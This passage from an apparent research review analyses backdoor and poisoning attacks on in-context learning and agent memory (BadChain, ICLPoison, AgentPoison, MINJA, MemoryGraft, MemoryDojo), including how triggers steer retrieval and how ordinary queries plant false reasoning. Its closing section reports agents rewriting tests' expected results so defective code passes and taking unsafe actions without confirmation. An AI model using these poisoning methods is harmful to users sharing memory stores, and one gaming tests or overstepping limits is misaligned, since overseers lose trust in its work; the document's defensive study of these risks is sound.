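The theorem assumes that the task concept, when it applies, always gives the correct answer, and that the attack concept, when it applies, always gives the attacker's. But a task concept that is always correct would never produce a poisoned answer, so the poisoned factor would be zero. A single poisoned example would then reduce R to zero, and the attack would always succeed, however many clean examples surrounded it. The factor of 0.1 in the worked example is therefore possible only if the task concept is sometimes wrong.

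Suppose, for instance, the task concept in a two-way task gives the attacker's label on 9% of triggered questions and the attack concept gives it on 90%. With eight clean examples, the attack's success rate is 0.72 × 0.09 + 0.28 × 0.90, or about 0.32, which is above the bound of 0.28.

The clean factor has a similar problem. An ideal backdoor gives the attacker's answer when the trigger is present and the correct answer otherwise. A clean example is therefore equally likely under both concepts, so the clean factor is 1 and R stays at 0.10. The bound is 0.91 with either four or eight clean examples. Yet Ren and colleagues did reduce attack success by adding clean examples, even randomly chosen ones, presumably because the models they tested had learned something less precise than the ideal backdoor.

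Two concepts are also too few to explain why GPT-4 got almost every untriggered question wrong when Xiang and colleagues gave it few clean demonstrations. Those errors suggest at least two rival rules, one that applies the false step to every question and one that applies it only after the trigger. Clean examples are evidence mainly against the first rule. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses a model with any number of competing hypotheses and proposes that more complex ones need more evidence to overcome the prior. If that is right, a rule that depends on a trigger should be harder to teach than one that always applies.

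Liu objects to the Bayesian account as a whole in *In-Context Fixation*. When the eight demonstrations were labeled with a mix of five nonsense words, four models put 42–67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on the correct answer. Liu argues that a Bayesian learner would treat such varied nonsense as uninformative and fall back on what it already knew. But a Bayesian learner could also infer that the task is to reply with one of the five words, which would lead to the same behavior. The result is therefore evidence against some assumptions about which concepts the model considers, more than against Bayesian inference itself. It also points to a weakness in the theory, which can fit almost any behavior if researchers can choose the concepts after seeing the results.

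Another assumption is that the demonstrations are independent pieces of evidence, each multiplying the ratio by a fixed factor. Better measurements suggest that later examples count for less. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) studied how Llama 3.1 8B takes on a persona from up to 128 answered yes-or-no questions. Its mathematical model also has two competing concepts, but the logarithm of the odds grows with N^(1−α), where N is the number of examples and α is between 0 and 1. Predictions from the full version, which also covers direct changes to the network's internal activity, correlated at 0.98 with Llama's behavior on data not used to fit it.

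In Ren and colleagues' formula, the logarithm grows in direct proportion to the number of examples. A discount on additional examples would weaken the defense of adding clean ones. If α were 0.5 and the discount applied to the clean examples in the table, going from four to eight would lower the bound from 0.66 to about 0.50 instead of 0.28. Adding more bad examples can also reduce their effect. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Gemini was most affected by two to eight examples of bad financial advice. Longer lists affected it less because it refused more often.

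The only direct evidence for the dual-learning hypothesis is one test on OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta. Ren and colleagues replaced the poisoned demonstrations with two written instructions, one describing the task of judging film reviews and the other describing the trigger rule. The model's output probabilities were similar with the demonstrations and with the instructions. This shows that examples and instructions can have similar effects, but that could also be true if the model didn't learn the task and the trigger rule as separate concepts.

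### From labels to reasoning

In the formal set-up of *ICLShield*, every poisoned example has the same answer, such as "negative" for any review that contains the trigger. BadChain's target answer changes with the question. In the chocolate problem, it is 81.9, which is the correct answer multiplied by 2.1. For BadChain, the attack concept therefore has to be a rule for computing answers, which the model can apply incorrectly.

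In Ren and colleagues' own tests of BadChain, the assumption that a model behaves perfectly under the attack concept is badly wrong for Llama 2 7B and somewhat wrong for Llama 3 8B. Without a defense, Llama 2 7B included the false step in 86.28% of its GSM8K responses but reached the exact target in only 8.34%. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 98.33% and 69.07%.

The theorem's measure of success also fits such tasks poorly, because it compares the attacker's answer only with the correct one. If a model gave the attacker's answer 8% of the time, the correct answer 2% of the time and some other number the remaining 90% of the time, the measured attack success would be 80%.

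One could repair this by treating the false step, rather than the final number, as the output. The solution would then be the same under both concepts until the last line, where one ends and the other multiplies by 2.1. An unneeded multiplication is very unlikely under the task concept, so the poisoned factor would be tiny and a few examples would be enough. This is consistent with BadChain's high success.

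The repaired version still does not explain why the written step matters so much. An unexplained jump from 39 to 81.9 is also very unlikely under the task concept, yet examples of that kind rarely worked. The formula can account for this only if the model gives a much lower prior probability to a rule that multiplies without writing the step. The explanation then depends on the prior ratio, which Ren and colleagues treat as given by the task and the attack. The formula also has no term for the position of the trigger or the false step, though moving either one can make the attack fail.

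The account is useful for thinking about a prompt as a set of competing patterns, where the balance of examples and the model's prior knowledge both affect which one the model follows. It does not yet provide numbers that a defender could rely on for multi-step reasoning.

### False steps without a trigger

Many bad examples have no trigger and no attacker. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2024) tested demonstrations in which the questions and answers are correct but the reasoning contains extra steps that don't belong. Some of these steps were true but irrelevant, such as a remark in the middle of a sum about the number of oceans. Others were relevant but wrong, such as a base-10 sum inserted into the working of a base-9 addition problem. The rest of the working ignores the inserted sum.

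The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy with three demonstrations in every row but the first. The last two rows use the highest noise level, which adds about six stray steps to the eight in a typical addition solution.

| Prompt | Base-9 addition | Translating commands into actions | Family relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 7.2% | 8.8% | 40.0% |
| Clean demonstrations | 46.4% | 32.7% | 45.7% |
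| Reasoning swapped between examples | 34.5% | 32.8% | 39.7% |
| Irrelevant steps added | 26.6% | 23.0% | 41.4% |
| Wrong steps added | 6.0% | 22.7% | 28.3% |

Swapping the reasoning between examples pairs each sound solution with the wrong question. On base-9 addition, this lowered the score by 12 points, while wrong steps lowered it by 40 and canceled the whole benefit of the demonstrations. The model evidently depends more on the steps in a solution than on whether the solution matches its question. This extends Min and colleagues' finding about labels, since a mismatch between question and answer does limited harm as long as the examples still show a sound method.

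On base-9 addition, going from one to five demonstrations roughly doubled accuracy when they were clean, from 24.8% to 50.5%, but lowered it from 11.3% to 5.7% when they were heavily corrupted. Google's Gemini Pro was much better at the task, scoring 88.0% with clean demonstrations, but it lost 66.8 points when they contained a medium level of wrong steps. Majority voting raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46.4% to 61.5% with clean demonstrations, but only from 6.0% to 7.5% with heavily corrupted ones.

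A later experiment seems at first to contradict this. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested open models, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, on demonstrations that had either correct reasoning and a false answer or false reasoning and a correct answer. For word problems, the false reasoning swapped plus with minus and multiplication with division. Neither kind of demonstration made much difference with four or five examples, but with 40, each kind cut accuracy by about half on GSM8K and on questions about dates.

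The difference is most likely due to how well the models could already do each task. GPT-3.5 could hardly do base-9 addition without demonstrations, so it had little prior ability to counteract a bad example. Training data contains many ordinary word problems, and a few swapped signs do not change how models solve them. In Bayesian terms, the prior ratio is high for GSM8K and low for base-9 addition, so misleading a model on GSM8K takes more bad examples. The comparison is also less clear because the studies used different models, and because Zhou and colleagues added wrong steps while Yang and colleagues altered existing ones.

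Yang and colleagues' third task was to say whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips. False answers did the most damage on this task, and false reasoning did very little. The task has only two possible answers, so swapping them creates a consistent rule, and even the 8-billion-parameter model learned to give the opposite answer. The false answers on GSM8K were random numbers, so they could weaken the model's performance but not teach it a rule. BadChain works with a handful of examples on a task that models know well, probably because its false step is the same every time.

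### Correct labels, altered text

ICLPoison alters the text of the examples but not their labels, and it does not add a false rule. The attack relies on the finding that a model condenses what it has learned from the demonstrations into its hidden states, the lists of numbers each layer computes as it processes the prompt. In a preliminary test, He and colleagues added random noise to these numbers in Llama 2 7B. Accuracy dropped, and it dropped further when they added noise to every layer instead of only the most informative one. The attack therefore searches for small changes to the text that shift the hidden states in all layers at once.

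On SST-2, a set of film reviews labeled positive or negative, Llama 2 7B scored 88.6% with clean examples and 82.1% with random labels. Its accuracy fell to 18.5% when He and colleagues kept the labels correct but replaced up to five words in each example's text with near-synonyms. The altered examples prepared on the Llama model also lowered GPT-4's accuracy, from 95.1% to 81.5%.

A score of 18.5% on a two-way task is far worse than guessing. Either the model was systematically reversing its answers, or it often replied with something that was not a valid label. Accuracy alone doesn't show which happened. A user could miss a reversed answer but would easily notice a reply that isn't a label.

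Those results come from altering every example in the store. When He and colleagues altered 10% of the examples, Llama 2's accuracy on SST-2 fell by a little over 7 points, and when they altered 20%, it fell by 15 points. Their prompts contained five randomly chosen examples, so at 10% only about 41% of prompts would include an altered one. The average loss in those prompts must have been around 17 points, which suggests that one or two altered examples can lower accuracy considerably.

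The two-concept account explains little about ICLPoison, because the attacker has no chosen answer for a second concept to produce. An altered example with a correct label should, if anything, count as evidence for the task concept. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports that even correct examples that nobody has tampered with can lower accuracy merely because of how they are worded. A later section discusses this finding.

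### What can be proved in simpler models

Some researchers study tasks simple enough for mathematical proof. One is linear regression, where each demonstration pairs some input numbers with a value, and the model has to predict the value for a new input. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) examines linear transformers, a simplified version of the networks behind language models. Earlier work had shown that these learn to solve the task by, in effect, taking one step of gradient descent on the demonstrations (adjusting a formula once to reduce its errors). The paper proves that an attacker can make such a model output a value of the attacker's choice by altering a single token (one item in the prompt).

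Suppose four demonstrations each have input 1 and value 2. Starting from a slope of zero, one gradient step of suitable size sets the slope to the average of input times value, which is 2, so the model predicts 2 for a new input of 1. If an attacker changes one of the values to 42, the average becomes (2 + 2 + 2 + 42)/4 = 12, and the model predicts 12. To get any other prediction T, the attacker would set the value to 4T − 6. Adding clean examples does not prevent this, since the attacker can use a larger number. Clean examples help more when each example can have only a limited influence, as when the value must be one of two labels.

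*On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) studies that case. It treats an L-layer transformer as taking L steps of gradient descent on the misleading examples, starting from the best rule it could have learned in training. A few such examples rarely change the prediction, but the risk grows with their number, much as Yang and colleagues saw on GSM8K. The theory also predicts that deeper networks, and those trained on longer contexts, are harder to mislead.

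The prediction about depth need not conflict with Wei and colleagues' finding that larger models are more likely to follow flipped labels, though the two are hard to reconcile. In the theorem, depth means extra optimization steps in a network trained for a single task. Large language models differ from small ones in many other ways, including what they learned in training. Neither proof covers a model that writes out its reasoning, where a copied step becomes part of the text the model uses to produce the next step.

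## Poisoned traces in retrieval stores and agent memory

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker put examples directly into the prompt. An agent with a memory store finds examples by searching records of earlier tasks, most of which it wrote itself. An attacker has to get a record into the store and then wait for a search to select it. This is harder than editing a prompt, but one record can affect many later tasks, including those of people the attacker has never dealt with.

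### How an agent learns from its own traces

Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, describe the usual loop. For a new request q, the agent searches its memory store M for the k most similar past requests and puts them in the prompt, each with its trace R, as demonstrations:

> Retr(q) = {(q₁, R₁), …, (q_k, R_k)}

The model imitates these traces and produces a new one. If the task seems to have succeeded, the agent adds the new pair to the store, where later searches can find it:

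> M ← M ∪ {(q, R)}

The model's weights never change, but the agent improves at tasks it does often because it has more good examples of them.

The same loop can multiply a bad example. Suppose an office agent prepares a monthly sales report, and its store contains a forged trace of a similar report that omits the check for duplicate rows. The agent retrieves the trace and skips the check too. This month's file contains no duplicates, so the report is correct, the user accepts it, and the agent saves its own trace, which also omits the check. The store now holds two such traces, and deleting the forged one would leave the one the agent wrote itself.

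The loop has little protection against this. Searches rank records by shared words or by the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), and neither method measures whether a trace is sound. The test for success can also be weak or missing. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which a shopping agent saved only successful runs, but a medical-records agent and a question-answering agent saved everything because their users could not easily judge the results. If user feedback decides what the agent saves, an attacker posing as a user can approve the bad record.

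*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of copying with a planted instruction instead of a forged trace. It tested five memory systems, including A-MEM, which stores linked notes. Of the A-MEM searches that returned planted material, 39.7% included a later copy or rewrite. This rose to 62.8% after the researchers tuned the instruction's wording to the memory system. The benchmark does not let the agent re-save retrieved memories directly, so the copies came from the agent's new work or from the memory system's own rewriting.

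### Three stages that all have to succeed

A planted record does harm only if the agent stores it, retrieves it for a later task and follows it:

> P(later task affected) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(followed, if retrieved)

If the agent stores the poisoned record 90% of the time, retrieves it for 40% of later tasks and follows it in 50% of those, the attack affects 18% of later tasks. If the retrieval rate is 2% instead, the attack affects 0.9%, and it could not affect more than 2% even if the agent always stored and followed the record.

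An attack that uses BadChain's kind of trigger can fail at the retrieval step. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) tested such a trigger on EHRAgent, an agent that answers questions from hospital databases. In one set-up with GPT-3.5, the search returned only poisoned records for just 11.2% of the triggered questions. In those cases, the agent took the attacker's chosen action 72.5% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 8.1%, close to the 8.3% measured for the attack as a whole.

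For other models, storage is the weak point. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid false claims about a user in documents and tested whether an assistant saved them and acted on them in later conversations. The table shows results for two models when the claim was meant to change an agent's actions and the later request was on a related subject.

| Model | Saved | Retrieved | Followed | Product |
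|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% | 78.9% |

Claude seldom saved the claim but usually acted on it if it was already in memory. Multiplying the stage rates gives only an estimate, because the result is exact only if each rate covers the cases that passed the stage before. Pulipaka and colleagues measured the later stages on a common set of memories, regardless of which ones each model had saved. When they combined the stages properly, the results for their six models ranged from 3.0% to 66.0%, so the 78.9% estimate for GPT-5.4 is too high.

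Papers define "retrieval success rate" differently. *MemoryDojo* defines it as the share of later tasks for which the search returns any planted material. Chen and colleagues count a success only if every retrieved record is poisoned. The rate that Dash and colleagues report under this name combines retrieving the planted material with following it.

### AgentPoison: a trigger that steers the search

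Chen and colleagues designed AgentPoison to fix BadChain's retrieval problem. They choose a trigger that moves any question containing it into an otherwise empty region of the embedding space. The poisoned records contain the same trigger and fall in the same region, so they become the closest matches to the question. A question without the trigger still retrieves ordinary records.

The attacker needs to add a few records to the store and get the trigger into the user's question. Chen and colleagues suggest the store might belong to an outside retrieval service or draw on pages that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. They assume the attacker can inspect the model that computes the embeddings, though many of their triggers also worked with other embedding models.

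They tested three agents, adding 20 poisoned records to a driving agent's store of about 23,000 experiences, 4 to a question-answering agent's 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and 2 to EHRAgent's 700 past tasks. The poisoning rate for EHRAgent is therefore about 0.3%, although the paper's abstract gives a rate below 0.1% for all three agents.

On average, the search returned only poisoned records for 81.2% of triggered questions. In those cases, the agent chose the attacker's action, such as a sudden stop, 59.4% of the time. The final effect, such as a collision, occurred in 62.6% of all tests. The abstract's claim of more than 80% attack success therefore matches the retrieval rate, not the rate of the final effect. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 0.74 points on average.

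The three averages are hard to reconcile, since 81.2% of 59.4% is only 48.2%. Part of the gap could come from searches that returned a mix of poisoned and clean records, which do not count as retrieval successes but may still have misled the agent. Such searches can't explain one EHRAgent result with Llama 3, where retrieval succeeded every time and the agent chose the attacker's action in 21.5% of cases, yet the final effect occurred in 65.6%. This agent answered only 37.7% of questions correctly without an attack, so some of its ordinary failures may have counted as attack successes.

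The retrieval result is more convincing, because even with just one poisoned record in the store, the search returned only poisoned material for 62.0% of triggered questions on average. But AgentPoison still has BadChain's practical problem, which is that users have no reason to type the trigger.

### MINJA: poisoning through ordinary questions

Dong and colleagues avoid this problem by using a term the victim would type anyway. Their attack, MINJA, targets questions about a particular patient, medication, product or subject. In the medical example, the attacker wants questions about one patient to return another patient's data.

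The attacker first asks about the first patient and adds a false note that the data has moved to the second patient's record. If the agent accepts the note, it repeats the claim in its reasoning, looks up the wrong patient and saves the exchange. The attacker then asks similar questions, shortening the note each time. The saved exchanges serve as demonstrations, so the agent supplies the missing claim itself. The final records pair an ordinary question with reasoning that leads to the wrong patient. When a clinician later asks about the first patient, the agent is likely to retrieve these records.

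Dong and colleagues call the false claim a bridging step, and it serves much the same purpose as BadChain's added step. The attacker needs no special access to the store but must share it with the victim, as hospital staff might.

Across six combinations of agent, model and dataset, the agent produced the false reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's own questions and, on average, 76.8% of victims' later questions. The rate for victims' questions ranged from 57.0% on the hospital database MIMIC-III to 98.9% for a GPT-4o shopping agent. Both rates count the false reasoning, whether or not the final answer was wrong.

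The stores in these tests were small, with four legitimate records at the start for EHRAgent and none for the other agents. For EHRAgent and the shopping agent, the researchers then mixed 15 attack questions with 50 harmless ones that didn't mention the victim's term. When the victim asked a question, the store therefore held almost no legitimate records on the same subject that could be retrieved instead of the poisoned ones.

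Raising the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100 lowered the attack's success rate on MIMIC-III from 68.9% to 31.1%. The rate fell only from 95.6% to 88.9% on eICU, another hospital database, where the attack swapped medications, and it hardly changed on the shopping site. Dong and colleagues suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and similarly structured from one patient to the next, so a question about one patient can easily retrieve a record about another.

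Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested the attack on a store that already contained six legitimate records, including two about the targeted patient. The attack's success rate fell from 62% to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini, and from 52.94% to zero with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The search returned at most three records, so the two legitimate ones about the patient could take most of the places.

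The drop is large, but it comes from a weaker attack. Sunil and colleagues submitted only two attack questions per attempt and tested one pair of patients. They also retrieved records by comparing spelling, while Dong and colleagues mainly used embeddings. The number of attempts behind each rate is unclear. The paper describes 50 variants of the attack, but neither 6.67% nor 52.94% is possible with exactly 50 attempts. The result still suggests that an agent is harder to mislead about a patient whose records it often handles than about one it has never seen.

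### MemoryGraft: forged successes in a document

MemoryGraft's records are the closest of the three to the forged sales report. Srivastava and He wrote records that describe apparently successful data-analysis tasks and recommend unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation or sending data to an outside service. The attacker puts these records in a document the agent is likely to read, such as a software project's notes. The agent saves them, and a later request on a similar subject can retrieve them without any trigger.

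The researchers tested MetaGPT's DataInterpreter, an agent that writes and runs code to analyze data, with GPT-4o. Their document supplied 110 records, 100 harmless and 10 poisoned. They then ran 12 ordinary requests, for which the agent retrieved 48 records in total, 23 of them (47.9%) poisoned. If the search had picked records at random, about four would have been poisoned.

The agent used two searches, one based on shared words and one on embeddings, and combined their results. A poisoned record therefore needed to match a request in only one of these ways. But Srivastava and He wrote both the requests and the records, and both covered subjects such as checking data formats and removing personal information. The attacker's document also supplied all the harmless records, so the test is weak evidence of how often the agent would retrieve poisoned records from a store that also held a company's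 own history.

The experiment measured retrieval, not changes in behavior. The paper says the agent adopts the unsafe shortcuts but does not report how often. The result would still be 23 out of 48 if the agent ignored every poisoned record.

The attack also assumes that the agent runs code it finds in documents, because that code builds the poisoned store. An attacker who can get an agent to run arbitrary code may be able to steal files or alter results immediately. Poisoning the memory would then mainly help the attacker keep some influence after the session ends. Srivastava and He acknowledge that their attacker also knows which files the agent will read. They propose that agents sign their own records to expose forgeries (see "Tracking where examples came from").

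The three attacks differ in what they require and in what their tests measured:

| Attack | Access needed | Trigger | Legitimate records in the test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | Permission to add records, and a way to put the trigger in the user's question | A phrase chosen to steer the search | 700 to about 23,000 | Only poisoned records retrieved for 81.2% of triggered questions; final effect in 62.6% |
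| MINJA | An ordinary account on an agent with shared memory | A term the victim uses anyway | None to four at the start, plus 30 to 50 harmless questions in the main tests | False reasoning in 76.8% of responses to victims |
| MemoryGraft | A document that the agent reads and whose code it runs | None | 100 harmless records, all from the attacker | 23 of 48 retrieved records poisoned; behavior not measured |

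AgentPoison would give the most reliable retrieval to an attacker who can add records directly, but few attackers have both kinds of access it needs. MINJA is the most worrying for a service whose users share a memory store. MemoryGraft uses the most realistic records, but has the weakest evidence that it changes what an agent does.

### What happens in a store with more history

*MemoryDojo* measures all three stages in the most detail. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues add an instruction once to something the agent reads, such as an e-mail or a web page, and then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. They check whether the instruction enters memory, which later searches return it, and whether the agent carries it out. In their most demanding test, each memory system first processed about 50 harmless conversations containing roughly 500 messages. The agent ran on GPT-5.6-Luna.

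| Memory system | How it stores information | Saved | Retrieved in later tasks | Followed when retrieved | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 97.6% | 38.0% | 12.3% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | A graph of facts | 100% | 5.3% | 29.0% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | Several layers, one always in view | 96.0% | 7.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
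| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 47.6% | 19.4% | 13.3% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | Facts linked to the original episodes | 96.8% | 44.2% | 12.0% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

For A-MEM, 4.7% of later tasks were affected, which is the retrieval rate of 38.0% multiplied by the following rate of 12.3%. The retrieval rate already includes runs in which the system saved nothing, so multiplying by the first column as well would count storage twice.

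The low rates per task can be misleading, because each run contained many tasks. With Memora, the instruction affected 5.3% of later tasks but 45.2% of runs. If every later task had carried the same independent risk, a run of average length, with about 21 later tasks, would have had a 68% chance of at least one failure. The lower actual figure suggests that failures were concentrated in certain runs. Even one failure could be serious for a user if it sends an invoice to the wrong address.

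The earlier conversations weakened the attack mostly by making the instruction harder to retrieve. Adding them cut the retrieval rate by more than 30 percentage points with both A-MEM and Memora, but the agent followed the instruction about as often as before once it had retrieved it. With Letta, retrieval fell from 55.7% to 7.9%, and the agent never followed the instruction in the cases where it still retrieved it.

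More records do not always give this protection. *MemPoison* (2026) describes an attack that plants one record, with a trigger designed for retrieval, among 1,000 to 7,000 harmless ones. It reports precise retrieval even in large stores, and finds that AgentPoison and MINJA need more poisoned records to do as well. Together with Sunil and colleagues' result, this suggests that protection depends mainly on whether the store contains legitimate records that match the same question, because records about other subjects would offer little competition.

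Pulipaka and colleagues found that subject also mattered when the false claim was about a user's preferences or beliefs. A search returned the claim for 90–95% of related requests but 3–8% of unrelated ones. The complete attack succeeded for 41.0–73.9% of related requests, depending on the model, and for at most 1.0% of unrelated ones. A forged trace about a common task is therefore likely to do more harm than one about a rare task, as long as it can compete with the legitimate traces.

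A system's vulnerability also depends on how it stores information. Another paper with the same main title, *MemPoison: Uncovering Persistent Memory Threats and Structural Blind Spots in LLM Agents* (2026), compares ten agents. Stores that keep text in intact chunks were the most vulnerable. Summarizing the text weakened the attack somewhat, and splitting it into separate facts weakened the attack more. This is consistent with the results in *MemoryDojo*, where Mem0, which extracts facts, often failed to store the planted instruction.

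But rewriting does not remove all poisoned content. *MemMorph* (2026) uses false records that look like technical facts, incident reports or policy advice to influence which tools an agent chooses. The records were almost as effective after Mem0 processed them. They may have survived because, unlike instructions, they resemble the facts Mem0 is meant to keep. An agent that learns from traces also needs to preserve the details of how it did a task, so it can't condense its records as freely as an assistant that remembers a user's preferences.

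A planted instruction can have more effect in later tasks than when the agent first reads it. After Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues tuned the wording for A-MEM, the agent carried out the instruction in 19.4% of the sessions where it first read the text, but in 44.0% of later tasks. The tests favored the attack because they started with an empty store and stayed within one type of work. They still show that a developer who watches only the session in which an agent reads a suspicious document could miss most of the harm.

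Neither *MemoryDojo* nor *Hidden in Memory* tested forged traces. Dash and colleagues did, but their figures do not separate how often agents retrieved the forged traces from how often they followed them once retrieved. No published study appears to have tracked forged traces through all three stages in a large store of legitimate traces about similar work. This case matters most for agents that learn from experience, and the existing results give only a rough idea of the risk.

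### Demonstrations and real incidents

The clearest evidence of real attempts comes from Microsoft (2026). Over 60 days, its security researchers found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant promotional messages in the memory of AI assistants. Many were behind buttons for summarizing a web page. Clicking one opened an assistant with a ready-made request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

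All of these prompts came from real businesses seeking publicity, not from criminals. Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes, and says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. In several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behavior that others had reported in Copilot, Microsoft's own assistant. The prompts were instructions rather than worked examples, so they are evidence that people are trying to influence AI memory, but not that anyone is forging traces.

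Pulipaka and colleagues took attacks that had already succeeded in their experiments and tried them by hand on the public websites of three assistants. In 25 attempts on each, ChatGPT and Claude saved the false memory 24 times and Kimi 22 times. These rates are high partly because the researchers chose attacks they knew could work, and they measure only whether the false memory was saved.

Unit 42 (2025), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that indirect prompt injection could poison an AI's long-term memory. In 2026, Cisco researchers found a flaw in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which they named MemoryTrap. It could turn a routine step in a developer's work into a lasting prompt injection. Both teams were looking for weaknesses.

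The general technology press was covering the risk by November 2026. O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, quotes a security specialist who warns that an assistant may act on a planted fact weeks later, in a conversation unrelated to the attacker. The research supports the warning about persistence, but there appears to be no public account of a criminal using forged traces to steer an agent in ordinary use. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that this has not happened, because the resulting trace would look like the agent's own work and the attack could easily go unnoticed.

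OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes the problem in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications as "ASI06: Memory & Context Poisoning". Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* dates the list to December 9, 2025. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), which also describes MemoryTrap, a co-lead of the entry explains that the central concern is an agent that carries untrusted input into later work.

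That description covers false facts, planted instructions and forged traces. An attack can also fit more than one entry on the list. MemoryGraft poisons memory, but it first gets the agent to run code from a document, which fits another entry, "ASI05: Unexpected Code Execution". A developer who blocked that first step would stop the attack as Srivastava and He tested it, but not a forged trace that reached the store another way.

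## Correct examples that teach the wrong lesson

The forged sales report in the last section leaves out a check, so a careful reader could find the fault in it. Some misleading examples have no fault to find. Here are three solved problems that use a shortcut for multiplying by 11:

> 23 × 11: 2 + 3 = 5. Writing 5 between the digits gives 253.
>
> 34 × 11: 3 + 4 = 7. Writing 7 between the digits gives 374.
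>
> 52 × 11: 5 + 2 = 7. Writing 7 between the digits gives 572.

All three answers are right. But a model that uses the same method for 78 × 11 will add 7 and 8, write 15 between the digits and answer 7158 instead of 858. The method works only if the digits add up to less than 10, which is true of exactly half of all two-digit numbers. All three solutions use numbers that meet this condition, but none of them states it.

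A demonstration is correct but misleading if every step is true of its own problem, yet the model learns something from it that is false for other problems. Whether it misleads depends on which problems the model is given next, so the same three solutions would be harmless to someone who only asked about 24 and 61.

### Correct but not useful

*When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* defines correctness and usefulness separately. A demonstration is correct if its answer is the one the task assigns to its question. Its usefulness is the difference it makes to the model's errors:

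> usefulness of an example = error rate without it − error rate with it

A negative value means the example does harm. The value can change with the other examples in the prompt and the questions the model is asked, whereas its correctness stays the same.

The researchers changed the questions in demonstrations and updated the answers to keep them correct. In film reviews, they negated the praise, as in a sentence where the writer "can't say" a film is wonderful, and changed the label from positive to negative. When all 32 demonstrations were of this kind, Llama 2 7B's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 96.4% to 56.9%, not far above guessing. Replacing the reviews with unrelated facts, such as a sentence about the sunrise, did only mild harm. The researchers suggest that the model learned the reversal as part of the rule and applied it to reviews without a negation.

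A second experiment used logic problems with eight demonstrations. The researchers added distracting facts to the demonstration problems and shuffled the premises, but left the reasoning and answers unchanged. The table shows accuracy on the hardest problems.

| Model | No demonstrations | Clean demonstrations | All demonstrations altered | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0% | 57.8% | 51.9% | 10.2% |
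| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.5% | 74.5% | 67.6% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 59.3% | 75.2% | 71.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 73.3% | 71.5% | 69.7% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 82.0% | 87.1% | 86.6% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 84.6% | 1.5% |

The losses in the last column are relative, so the 9.3% for Qwen2.5 14B is a drop of 6.9 percentage points. The larger recent models lost less than 2%. Both Qwen2.5 models still did much better with the altered demonstrations than with none, while Llama 3.1 8B did slightly worse.

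Two of the newer models, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 31B, did a little worse with clean demonstrations than with none. The differences are under two points, so they may not mean much, but they suggest that correct examples can slightly reduce performance when a model can already do the task.

The logic experiment mostly measures distraction, because the altered problems don't suggest any false rule. The film reviews come closer to teaching a wrong lesson, and they did far more damage.

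### Wrong lessons from honest work

A wrong lesson can last if an agent writes it down. Many agents record lessons through reflection, a step in which they read their past traces and write general rules from them. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when every past session is harmless and the agent writes its own notes.

In one experiment, an agent repaired outdated software tests over ten sessions. The code was correct, so changing the tests was the right repair. The agent then faced the opposite case, in which a correct test had caught a real defect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 edited the test to stop it from catching the defect in 11.0% of cases without memory and 78.0% with its own notes. For Sonnet 5, the rate rose from 3.2% to 82.3%. Across five Claude models, 79% of these bad edits rewrote the test's expected result to match the code's output,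 which had been the right repair in the earlier sessions.

Liang and colleagues describe the error in terms of scope. Let H be the agent's past sessions and m the note it writes about them. sc(H) is the set of situations in which the lesson from those sessions holds, and sc(m) is the set of situations the note covers. A note is too broad if sc(m) includes situations outside sc(H).

In the multiplication example, sc(H) contains only numbers whose digits add up to less than 10. A note that says "to multiply a two-digit number by 11, write the sum of its digits between them" covers every two-digit number. An agent that follows the note exactly will get every problem outside sc(H) wrong, which is half of all problems if all two-digit numbers are equally common. If the note also says that the digits must add up to less than 10, the agent will never use the shortcut where it fails.

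Agents don't always respect the limits of a note. In another experiment, users told an agent during minor clean-up jobs to stop asking for confirmation. Sonnet 4.6 later took unsafe actions in about 80% of simulated high-stakes tasks with its notes and less than 1% without them. Most notes were broader than the user's request, but narrow notes gave little protection. Notes rated fairly narrow in scope led to unsafe actions 79.1% of the time, compared with 86.0% for those rated broadest.

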